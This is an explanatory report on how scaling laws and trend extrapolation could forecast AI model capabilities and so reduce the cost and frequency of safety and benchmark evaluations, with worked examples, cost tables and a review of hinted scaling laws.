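# How the accuracy of capability forecasts affects the cost and frequency of AI evaluations

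## What are capability forecasts and evaluations, and why might one save on the other?

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. A capability forecast is a prediction, made before anyone tests the model, of how it will perform, ideally with a margin of error. AI developers produce both, and a developer who could predict a test result well enough would learn little by running the test. How much testing a forecast can replace depends on what the developer wants to know and what happens if the forecast is wrong.

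AI evaluations take very different forms. Many are automated benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that software grades. Others are human uplift studies, which compare participants given access to a model with participants who have only ordinary tools such as web search. A benchmark run can finish within days, while a large uplift study can take months to plan, run and analyse (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*).

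Whatever the format, evaluators have to choose the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that draw out the model's best performance. They call this elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to misjudge a model badly.

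Developers use evaluations to make some decisions during training. To choose between two training datasets, a team can train a small model on each, test both models, and train the large model on the dataset that gave the better result. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studies this procedure. Later, the developer must decide whether to release the finished model, often by comparing it with one already on the market. The most serious decision is whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum on the practices of its member companies, gives as a typical threshold the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

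### Scaling laws and trend extrapolation

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the compute, data or parameters used to train it. Performance usually means loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and measures losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43. Each step cuts the loss by 10%, so the forecast for the next tenfold step is about 2.19. These invented numbers follow a power law, loss = a × compute^(−b), with b about 0.046, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Real data can follow such lines closely. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes fits with only tiny deviations across several orders of magnitude.

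But nobody sets a capability threshold in units of loss, and a single skill can follow a quite different trend from overall loss. Ganguli and colleagues cite three-digit addition in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. A forecaster extrapolating from only the small versions would have predicted that the largest would get almost none right.

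Trend extrapolation extends the past progress of the best models over calendar time, without considering individual training runs. If the best model in the world scored 20% on some test two years ago, 35% last year and 50% this year, the forecast for next year is 65%. Much of the method's appeal is that outsiders can use it without knowing how a company trains its models. But it assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate, and the straight line in this example cannot hold for long because it would put the best model above 100% four years from now.

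Both methods depend on inputs that can change without warning. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions a developer makes when it uses current evaluations to predict what future models can do. One is that forecasters track everything that raises capability: architecture, data quality and algorithms as well as compute.

### Forecast error and measurement error

Forecast error is the gap between a model's predicted capability and its real capability. Measurement error is the gap between an evaluation's result and the model's real capability. This error has a random part, which varies between runs of a test, and a systematic part, or bias, which shifts every run in the same direction.

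If a model would answer exactly 50% of all questions of a certain kind correctly, the number it gets right on a test of 100 of them has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this calculation to show why a two-question lead between models means little. About 73% of such tests would give a score between 45 and 55, and about 96% a score between 40 and 60. Two honest evaluators could therefore report 44% and 57% for the same model without either making a mistake.

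Wang splits this randomness into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which arises because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the imagined model always answers half of all questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong, repeating the same 100 questions gives the same score every time, and the standard deviation of 5 appears only when the evaluator draws new questions. If it instead has an even chance on every question, averaging four answers to each would halve the noise. The distinction matters for saving on evaluations because repeating a fixed test reduces prediction noise but not data noise. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. People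 usually care about the latter, and estimates of it need wider error bars.

Bias is worse, because adding questions doesn't reduce it. Suppose the evaluator prompts the imagined model badly, which lowers its score by ten points. Its scores now scatter around 40%. With 400 questions the standard deviation falls from 5 points to about 2.5, and with 10,000 it falls to about half a point, but the scores are still centered ten points too low. Bias can also raise scores, for instance if the questions leaked into the training data.

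If the developer had predicted 60% for this model, whose true value is 50%, the forecast error would be 10 points. But nobody sees the true value. If the test returns 45%, the forecast looks 15 points off, and the developer cannot tell from that one result how much of the gap comes from the forecast and how much from the test. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers who use scaling laws to model capabilities tend to ignore measurement error, so their capability estimates fit particular benchmarks too closely.

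### Where the savings could come from

The most modest saving comes from asking fewer questions per test. Suppose a developer must act if a model's true score reaches 90%, and a good forecast puts it near 50%. Twenty-five questions will probably be enough, because a model with a true score of 90% would get 12 or fewer right less than once in a million tests. If the forecast is 85%, 25 questions are nearly useless, because the measured score has a standard deviation of about 7 points and the gap is only 5. Making that gap two standard deviations wide takes roughly 200 questions. These are standard calculations that account only for random noise. The forecaster has to predict the score on this particular test and give a realistic estimate of the forecast's error. A forecast can also replace some questions, since a prediction with a standard error of five points carries about as much information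 as the hypothetical 100-question test discussed earlier.

Developers already do something like this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may start with a subset of a benchmark and run the full suite only if the first results come close to an area of concern. The International Network calls it an open research question whether such reduced tests are good practice.

A developer could also run fewer kinds of test by using results from cheap ones to predict the results of expensive ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose this for uplift studies. They define uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it, and suggest using a regression to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Researchers would then run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

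This requires the relation between benchmark scores and real-world help to hold for models that did not exist when the relation was fitted. The present data give only weak support for assuming this. Vaccaro and colleagues report no results for their regression, and their survey of public studies shows why. Of the nine evaluations they list, four have no uplift ratio, and the other five provide a total of nine ratios on four different tasks. A regression with several benchmarks as inputs could fit nine points almost perfectly and still predict the tenth badly. The Frontier Model Forum also says that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a benchmark translates into real-world capability. It adds that a new ability, such as operating a computer, may call for a separate assessment even in a model that looks weaker on the usual benchmarks.

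Waiting longer between tests would save the most, because it removes whole rounds of evaluation. It requires the forecaster to estimate the speed of progress correctly, especially the fastest plausible speed. Suppose a threshold corresponds to 70% on some test, the best model scores 50%, and the trend is 10 points a year. The expected crossing is two years away, so an annual test seems more than frequent enough. But if progress could plausibly reach 40 points a year, the crossing could come in six months, and the annual test would reveal it six months late. Companies try to cover this risk with a safety buffer, responding some distance before the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can size this buffer properly. They worry that a dangerous capability may arrive together with the warning sign that was supposed to precede it, or so soon afterward that no practical schedule would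 include a test in between.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, better prompts and tools can also unlock abilities months after a model's release. A forecast used to justify a long gap between evaluations therefore has to account for these improvements as well as new models.

A company could instead test whenever a model's capability seems to have jumped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one company's policy for relying on this, because by the time the company notices a jump, the jump may already be larger than the safeguards can handle. It recommends testing at frequent, regular intervals. That is safer, but it gives up most of the saving.

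### Replacing a test and choosing a test

A forecast can replace a test or help someone decide which test to run. If a developer uses a forecast to choose between a short benchmark and a full one, a surprising score on the short benchmark will reveal a bad forecast. But if the developer skips the test because of the forecast, the mistake will go unnoticed at least until the model is in use.

In practice, early screening can easily replace the full assessment without anyone noticing. The Frontier Model Forum reports that models which developers expect to stay well below the frontier typically bypass the full assessment, and that the screening itself counts as evidence of lower risk. This may well be reasonable for a small model trained with little compute, but a developer who runs the full assessment only when the forecast is alarming will find many false alarms and never discover the dangers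 that forecasts missed. The spot checks proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues would help because they would test some models that were forecast to be low-risk. Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that forecasters had no track record yet, and they cannot build one unless their forecasts are checked.

How accurate a forecast needs to be also depends on the decision. A team ranking two training datasets needs only their order, so a forecast that is 5 points too high for both still ranks them correctly. Heineman and colleagues measure this with "decision accuracy", the share of pairs in which the small models come out in the same order as the large ones. They found that benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal (the spread between models) to noise (the variation in a model's score late in training) tended to have better decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79. A wrong choice loses some performance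 or wastes some compute, so over many such choices the team wants a low average error.

When a forecast is used to rule out a danger, its largest underestimates matter more than its average error. Suppose two forecasters each predict the scores of 100 models. The first is off by 2 points on 97 of them and underestimates the other three by 35 points, for an average error of about 3. The second is off by 6 points every time. If the danger threshold is 20 points above each prediction, the first forecaster overlooks three dangerous models and the second overlooks none. GPT-3's addition scores show that an error as large as 35 points is plausible. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and want uplift studies large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect at least 95% of the time. Even a study that meets this standard could miss one such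 effect in twenty.

A forecaster who wants to clear a model therefore has to bound the forecast's worst plausible error, and past test results are an unreliable basis for that bound. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If evaluators have under-elicited every model so far, scoring each one ten points below its true ability, a forecast fitted to those scores will also be ten points too low, and the next under-elicited test will appear to confirm it.

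## What does it cost to evaluate an AI model?

The computing bill for an automated benchmark is roughly the number of tasks, times the tokens the model uses per task, times the price per token. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and providers charge for them by the million. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on earth science and natural hazards, lists token counts and prices for ten models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used about 162,000 tokens per task at $50 per million, or about $8 a task and $3,272 for the whole benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Flash used more than twice as many tokens, but at $0.28 per million the benchmark cost $44. These figures use list prices, and a developer testing its own model probably pays less.

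The expensive benchmarks are mostly those that test agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on stopping such runs early, quotes prices from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that records the cost of running five software benchmarks. In June 2026, one pass of SWE-bench Verified, meaning one attempt by one configuration at each of its 500 real software problems, cost between $715 and $935 for three frontier models. A pass of the related SWE-bench Multimodal cost between $641, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $2,270. Gemini was the most expensive of the three on SWE-bench Verified, so the ranking of models by cost can change from one benchmark to another. A team tuning an agent may need dozens of passes, and thirty at $715 each would cost $21,450.

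Costs rise again when the agent has to do research. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one evaluation at about $9,500, including $8,000 for the agent's tokens and $1,320 for a second model that grades its work. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) cost $125,606 in total for 3,069 runs, with nine models each attempting 341 mathematical tasks.

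| Evaluation | What the price covers | US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 tasks, one model, one pass | 122–1,305 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks, one model, one pass | 715–935 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 tasks, one model, one pass | 641–2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| EarthVerse | Whole benchmark, one model | 43–3,272 | *EarthVerse* |
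| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, one attempt each | about 5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, one agent | about 9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each | about 40,000 | Hugging Face |
| AutoformBench | Nine models on 341 tasks, one run each | 125,606 | Arnal and colleagues |

Most of these prices cover a single attempt at each task. Making eight attempts would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000. Whether repeats are worth the money depends on the test. When Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times on 72 of their tasks, each model got the same outcome every time on 69 of them. Results were much less stable in *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026), a benchmark of finance work for construction firms, where the best agent succeeded in 67% of single attempts but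 succeeded all five times on only 38% of the tasks.

Even the $125,606 bill for AutoformBench is small for a large developer. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so the bill is at most about 0.25% of that. A university group, a journalist or a government institute may be unable to afford it. A forecast that saves only computing therefore helps outside evaluators more than it helps developers, who are more likely to run short of expert staff and time.

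### Where AutoformBench's money went

Each AutoformBench task gives an agent a theorem from an advanced mathematical text and asks for a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agent can test and revise its proof until it succeeds or has spent $200. If it gives up before spending $20, the software normally prompts it to continue. The 1,700 successful runs cost an average of about $28 each and the 1,369 unsuccessful ones about $57, so unsuccessful runs accounted for 61.8% of the total cost.

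Predicting exactly which tasks each model would fail could have saved $77,677. A cruder forecast that identified only the 59 tasks none of the nine models solved would have saved $29,921, or 24%.

Those 59 tasks would have been hard to identify in advance. Suppose the evaluators had already run eight of the models and were about to test the ninth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All eight had failed the same 125 tasks, so the natural forecast was that Astra would fail them too, but it solved 66 of them. Skipping all 125 would have saved the cost of the 59 tasks Astra did fail, but it would also have cut Astra's score from 281 to 215. Its lead over the second-best model, which scored 211, would have shrunk from 70 tasks to four.

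The forecast works much better in the other direction. If the evaluators had tested Astra first, they could have predicted that the other eight models would fail wherever Astra did. Astra failed on 60 tasks, and the other models together solved only one of these. Cancelling their 480 runs on these tasks would have lowered no model's score by more than one task. It would have saved at least $18,000, even if Astra's own runs on the 59 unsolved tasks had all reached the $200 limit. Arnal and colleagues tried neither rule, but both results follow from their published counts. On this benchmark, testing a strong model can replace some tests of weaker ones. This doesn't help a developer test a new frontier model, because there are no results from a stronger model to forecast from.

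Money spent on failed runs is still useful in a safety evaluation, because a failed run provides evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability, while a cancelled run provides no such evidence.

### Why testing the best models does not get cheaper

Although AI computing gets cheaper quickly, testing the best models has become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with token counts from the research organisation Epoch AI to calculate the cost of running three benchmarks, one of science questions, one of competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of testing the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The cost across all models stayed level or rose.

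Both can be true because the first figure tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score, while the second tracks the cost of testing the best model, whose score keeps rising. Suppose this year's best model scores 60% and costs $100 to test, and next year another model reaches 60% for $15. By then the best model scores 75%, but it is larger and reasons longer before answering. If it needs 40 times as much computing as the $15 model, it costs $600 to test. The cost of testing a model that scores 60% has fallen by a factor of almost 7, while the cost of testing the best model has risen by a factor of 6.

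The real ranges are wide, partly because there are only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, the 90% confidence interval for the yearly fall in cost runs from a factor of 32 to a factor of 0.7, which would be a rise. Still, a developer's safety evaluations mostly concern its newest models, so the rising price of frontier runs is the one that matters to it. Each frontier run it can safely skip because of a forecast saves more money than it would have a year earlier.

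Another drawback of waiting for prices to fall is that by the time a test for a dangerous capability is cheap, the capability itself will be cheap too. Cottier (2025) argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year, while the capabilities under test soon become cheap enough for many people to use.

### Experts, participants and time

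Evaluating a model takes expert work as well as computing. For AutoformBench, experts with at least a PhD wrote 341 theorems and their supporting definitions in Lean. A second expert then reviewed each theorem, and the authors checked them again with the help of AI models. Srivastava released 1,014 task specifications for CFAgentBench, but turned only 40 into tested, automatically graded tasks, and ran his models on those. Comparing models with people adds more work. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills from the evaluation organisation METR, uses 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours, for a total of up to 568 hours.

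The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment, with the more expensive types generally providing stronger evidence. The cheapest is a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one that evaluators have already judged safe. It relies mostly on automated benchmarks and can be finished within days. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than the old one, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. This inference can fail if the earlier judgment was wrong or if biology scores are a poor measure of real danger.

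A bottleneck assessment tests a skill, such as carrying out laboratory procedures, that experts believe an attacker must acquire before causing serious harm. Evaluators often compare the model with human experts, and they may use a version that refuses fewer requests, since an attacker might get around the refusals. For a model near a capability threshold, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. The result is evidence about a specific route to harm, which benchmark scores generally don't provide. But the experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck, and a model that fails the test could still help an attacker in some other way.

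A threat simulation assessment follows a large part of an attack from beginning to end, with safe substitutes for anything dangerous. For biological misuse, this can be an uplift trial with novices. The Frontier Model Forum considers this the most direct measure of risk, but calls such trials "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run one for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models.

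*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and ordinary internet sources, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. There were 39 four-hour sessions, so full attendance would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $20 an hour, that time would cost about $480,000, excluding the laboratory, materials and staff.

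Four participants with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. Models had been doing very well on biology benchmarks, so a forecast based on those scores alone would probably have predicted more help. But so few people finished that the trial, though expensive, measured the effect imprecisely. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, also with a wide interval.

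The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, and its results covered models from mid-2025. Developers can release several models in the time that the laboratory work for such a trial takes. According to the release reports that Arnal and colleagues cite, Anthropic documented Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 between 28 May and 24 July 2026, a period exactly as long as the trial's laboratory work. To apply the trial's results to any of these models, a developer would have to use them as a starting point for predicting how much more help the newer model gives than the 2025 models.

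Testing can also delay a release, though a developer may shorten the tests instead. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single access point with usage limits, so a bigger budget would not necessarily buy them more runs. With less time for elicitation, they are more likely to underestimate the model's capabilities. A forecast could help even if no tests are cancelled, because a developer that knows months ahead which tests a model will need can hire experts and recruit participants in advance. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can also limit the delay by releasing the model to a small group, with precautionary safeguards, while detailed tests continue.

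### Fixed costs and per-run costs

A developer pays the fixed costs of writing tasks, building the software that runs them and measuring human performance only once, however many models it tests. Each run adds costs for tokens, processors, grading and participants' time. If a developer cancels a run because of a forecast, it saves only these per-run costs.

Suppose a benchmark costs $500,000 to build and $5,000 per model to run. Testing ten models costs $550,000, and a forecast that lets the developer skip half the runs saves $25,000, less than 5%. Now suppose a human trial costs $100,000 to design and $500,000 per model to run. Testing ten models costs $5.1 million, and skipping half the trials saves $2.5 million, or 49%. These invented figures illustrate the appeal of Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to keep the cheap benchmark runs and cancel most of the expensive human trials.

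Developers may also have to pay the fixed costs again sooner than planned, because they have to replace a benchmark once the best models score near the top. Astra solved 82% of AutoformBench's tasks in the first published results, so the benchmark may not distinguish the best models for long. Forecasting model performance before building a benchmark could save money, because developers who expect models to master a planned test soon can build a harder one instead.

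## How well can scaling laws predict a model's scores before it is trained?

A developer choosing which tests to build for its next large model needs to predict a score, but scaling laws usually predict loss. Developers can forecast the score by fitting two curves, one relating training compute to loss and the other relating loss to accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. They extend the first curve to the compute planned for the large model, then use the second to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score.

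Take the three imaginary small models introduced earlier, whose losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43 led to a forecast of 2.19 for a model with ten times more compute. Suppose that on a 100-question test they get 0, 0 and 2 or 3 answers right. Accuracy tends to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at first, then climbs steeply and levels off. A simple version is accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(m − loss))), where m is the loss at which a model gets half the questions right and k sets the steepness of the climb. Very different values of k fit these results:

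| Steepness k | Accuracy at loss 3.00 | At 2.70 | At 2.43 | Forecast at 2.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 97% |

The forecast could be 15% or 97%, and the small models' scores give almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Errors in the predicted loss

Forecasts of loss can be very accurate. The Marin project trained Delphi, a set of open models, with one recipe and increasing amounts of compute. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the card for one of the smaller models, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOPs) to train, 300 times the compute used for the forecast.

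Such accuracy depends on how well the developer trains the small models, which requires good hyperparameters. These are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but predicted the larger models poorly, and with 256 it became accurate. Good combinations are also rarer for the smallest models. About 8% of random combinations brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A developer who tries too few will therefore measure losses that are too high, especially for the smallest models, and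 the fitted curve will have the wrong slope.

Extrapolating far beyond the data is unreliable even when the tuning is good. The usual formula is loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ, where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants to fit. The constant ε is the floor, meaning the loss that would remain however large the model became. Small models have losses far above the floor, so their results are little help in estimating it, yet it makes up most of the predicted loss at very large scale. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the formula to separate samples of training runs, the curves were similar near the data but diverged beyond it. They also compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Which version looked better at large scale depended on whether they assumed that both had the same floor.

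### From loss to accuracy

A small error in the loss forecast changes predicted accuracy most where the sigmoid is steep. In the example with k = 15, a loss 1% higher than forecast would lower the large model's accuracy from 50% to 42%. For the model with a loss of 2.43, the same 1% increase would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, encountered both problems when they made a two-step forecast of the Delphi models' scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. They measured loss on the benchmark's worked solutions. When they fitted both curves to the smaller models alone, the forecast stayed near zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 percentage points. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers gave them enough data to fit the sigmoid, but a developer training the world's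 most capable model would have no stronger models to add. Even with the better fit, small errors in predicted loss led to large errors in predicted accuracy, because the largest Delphi model was close to the steepest part of the curve.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained a deeper reason why accuracy is harder to predict than loss. They traced how a multiple-choice score is calculated, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The evaluator divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, and marks the question correct if the right option has the largest share.

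Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 6%. A forecaster might have predicted that the probability of the correct option would double, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong options will change.

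Schaeffer and colleagues found that on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the correlations were weaker still for accuracy. The Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities, did not restore the lost correlation. These results concern individual questions, and some of the irregularity will average out over a whole benchmark.

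Scores on whole benchmarks are often still hard to predict, though. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, accuracy fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. The details of the experiment also mattered. Two studies shared ten tasks but found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one study found a clean scaling law, while in the other, which gave the models fewer answer options, accuracy did not rise steadily.

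The 39% is the share of tasks on which results followed a simple curve. It doesn't measure how large a developer's forecast error would be on the rest. Some of the irregularity came from weak experiments. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one of the two studies, but only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie, Hu and Cho thought better methods might overcome some of these difficulties.

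### How hinted scaling laws work

*Hinted Scaling Laws* gets information from weak models by making the benchmark easier. The evaluator gives each model a controlled amount of help, measured by the hint level H, where H = 0 is the original test. One kind of hint, truncation, shows the model the start of a worked solution, such as the first 30% at H = 0.3. Another, masking, hides random words throughout the solution, and H is the share of words left visible. Van Adrichem and colleagues removed the final answers from these solutions so that the models could not copy them.

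Showing weak models part of the solution raises their scores substantially. Without hints, Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs solved more than 7% of the problems.

A single formula, the joint law, then relates accuracy to both the model's scale and the hint level:

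accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, and C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters. A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, L is its lower end, and F is a floor for models too weak to show any progress. The formula adds the effects of scale and hints, so a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 5, raising H by 0.2 would have the same effect as training with ten times the compute. Hinted tests of small models can therefore substitute for ordinary tests of larger ones. The evaluator makes the forecast by entering the large model's compute and setting H to zero.

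The exchange rate is only roughly constant. For masking and truncation, the joint law differed from the measured accuracies by a little over 3 points on average, compared with less than 2 points for curves fitted separately to each model and hint level.

A third kind of hint, logit mixing, worked best on Delphi. It uses a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution. At every step, the software multiplies the teacher's scores for each possible next token by H and adds them to the small model's scores. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. When they repeated the forecast with nine different sets of small models, the error averaged 3.3 points and never exceeded 6.6.

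### How much hints reduced the error

Van Adrichem and colleagues also forecast scores for four families of released models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3). They used two harder benchmarks, the AIME mathematics competition and a 176-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many academic subjects. Across the families and benchmarks they evaluated, the median error was 4.3 percentage points for forecasts that used hints and 21 for an ordinary law, which is a sigmoid fitted only to the unhinted scores. In one case, the ordinary law was fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models and predicted almost 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts was off by 3 points.

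Their main results cover five pairs of model family and benchmark: Delphi on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on HLE. They excluded a pair if every model scored zero on the original test, which makes the forecast trivial, or if every model scored above zero. They must have counted scores near the floor as zero, because they kept Qwen3 on HLE even though its smallest models scored 2% to 3%. They moved the three excluded pairs to an appendix: Qwen3 on AIME, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on HLE. They did not run Qwen3.5 on AIME.

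Excluding pairs in which every model scores above zero makes hints look more useful, because in those pairs an ordinary scaling law has a trend to extrapolate. For example, even the smallest Qwen3 model scored 13% on AIME. The fall from 21 points to 4.3 therefore applies to benchmarks that small models can barely do, and hints will probably help less on easier ones.

Whether the ordinary law forecasts too high or too low depends on which small models it is fitted to. The forecast for Delphi described in the caption of the paper's first figure was too high, and came from a fit to the three smallest models, which had at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The forecast described in the text was 13 points too low, and came from a fit to all models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs. Including models up to 10²² FLOPs reduced that error by only one point. A developer therefore can't correct an ordinary law by always adding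 the same allowance, and for safety, a forecast that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high.

### Post-training

The Delphi models have only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Before releasing a model, companies also put it through post-training, which may teach it to follow instructions or reward it for solving problems. Post-training can change scores a great deal without changing the pretraining compute that a scaling law takes as its input. The model card for *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* reports that reinforcement learning raised the largest Delphi model's average reward on hard maths problems from about 4% to about 29%. This reward was measured during training, so the gain on unseen problems may be smaller.

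Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, predict the upper end of the range of scores. They collected results for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid curve below which 98% of models at a given pretraining compute should fall. They chose this over predicting the best score because a single unusual model can set the record. One version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard maths problems, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but they note that such outliers can come from leaked test questions.

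They then checked whether the curves held for later models. They fitted each curve to the models of one period, such as July to September 2024, and measured the share of the next period's models that fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, that share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the curves missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

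These figures are shares of models, not errors in test scores. If 96% of new models fall below the curve instead of the expected 98%, twice as many as expected are above it, and the coverage error doesn't measure how far above. The check also used only amounts of compute that the earlier period had already covered, so a developer about to train its largest model yet can take little reassurance from it.

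Maths was the main exception, because the attainable score kept rising. In a fit that included release dates, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Post-training also raised scores much more on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, a test of following instructions, than on the other four benchmarks. A forecast based only on a model's size would have done badly on the skills that post-training improves most, while one based on release dates would at least include past improvements in post-training.

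### What a forecast costs

Forecasting a large model's score requires evaluating smaller models. For logit mixing, van Adrichem and colleagues had each small Delphi model answer 256 GSM8K problems 64 times without hints and 32 times at each of 28 hint levels, or 245,760 answers per model. They trained three versions of each small model from different random starting points, so even the forecast from the three smallest sizes used nine models and about 2.2 million answers. Testing the largest model directly, with 64 attempts at each problem, took 16,384 answers.

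The small models take little computing to run, but the teacher has 8 billion parameters and runs alongside them, so a hinted answer takes about a third as much computing as an answer from the 25-billion-parameter target. By this rough calculation, the forecast took about 40 times as much computing as the test whose result it predicted. A developer could probably manage with fewer answers. Still, the forecast's main benefit is that it comes before the developer has paid for the large training run.

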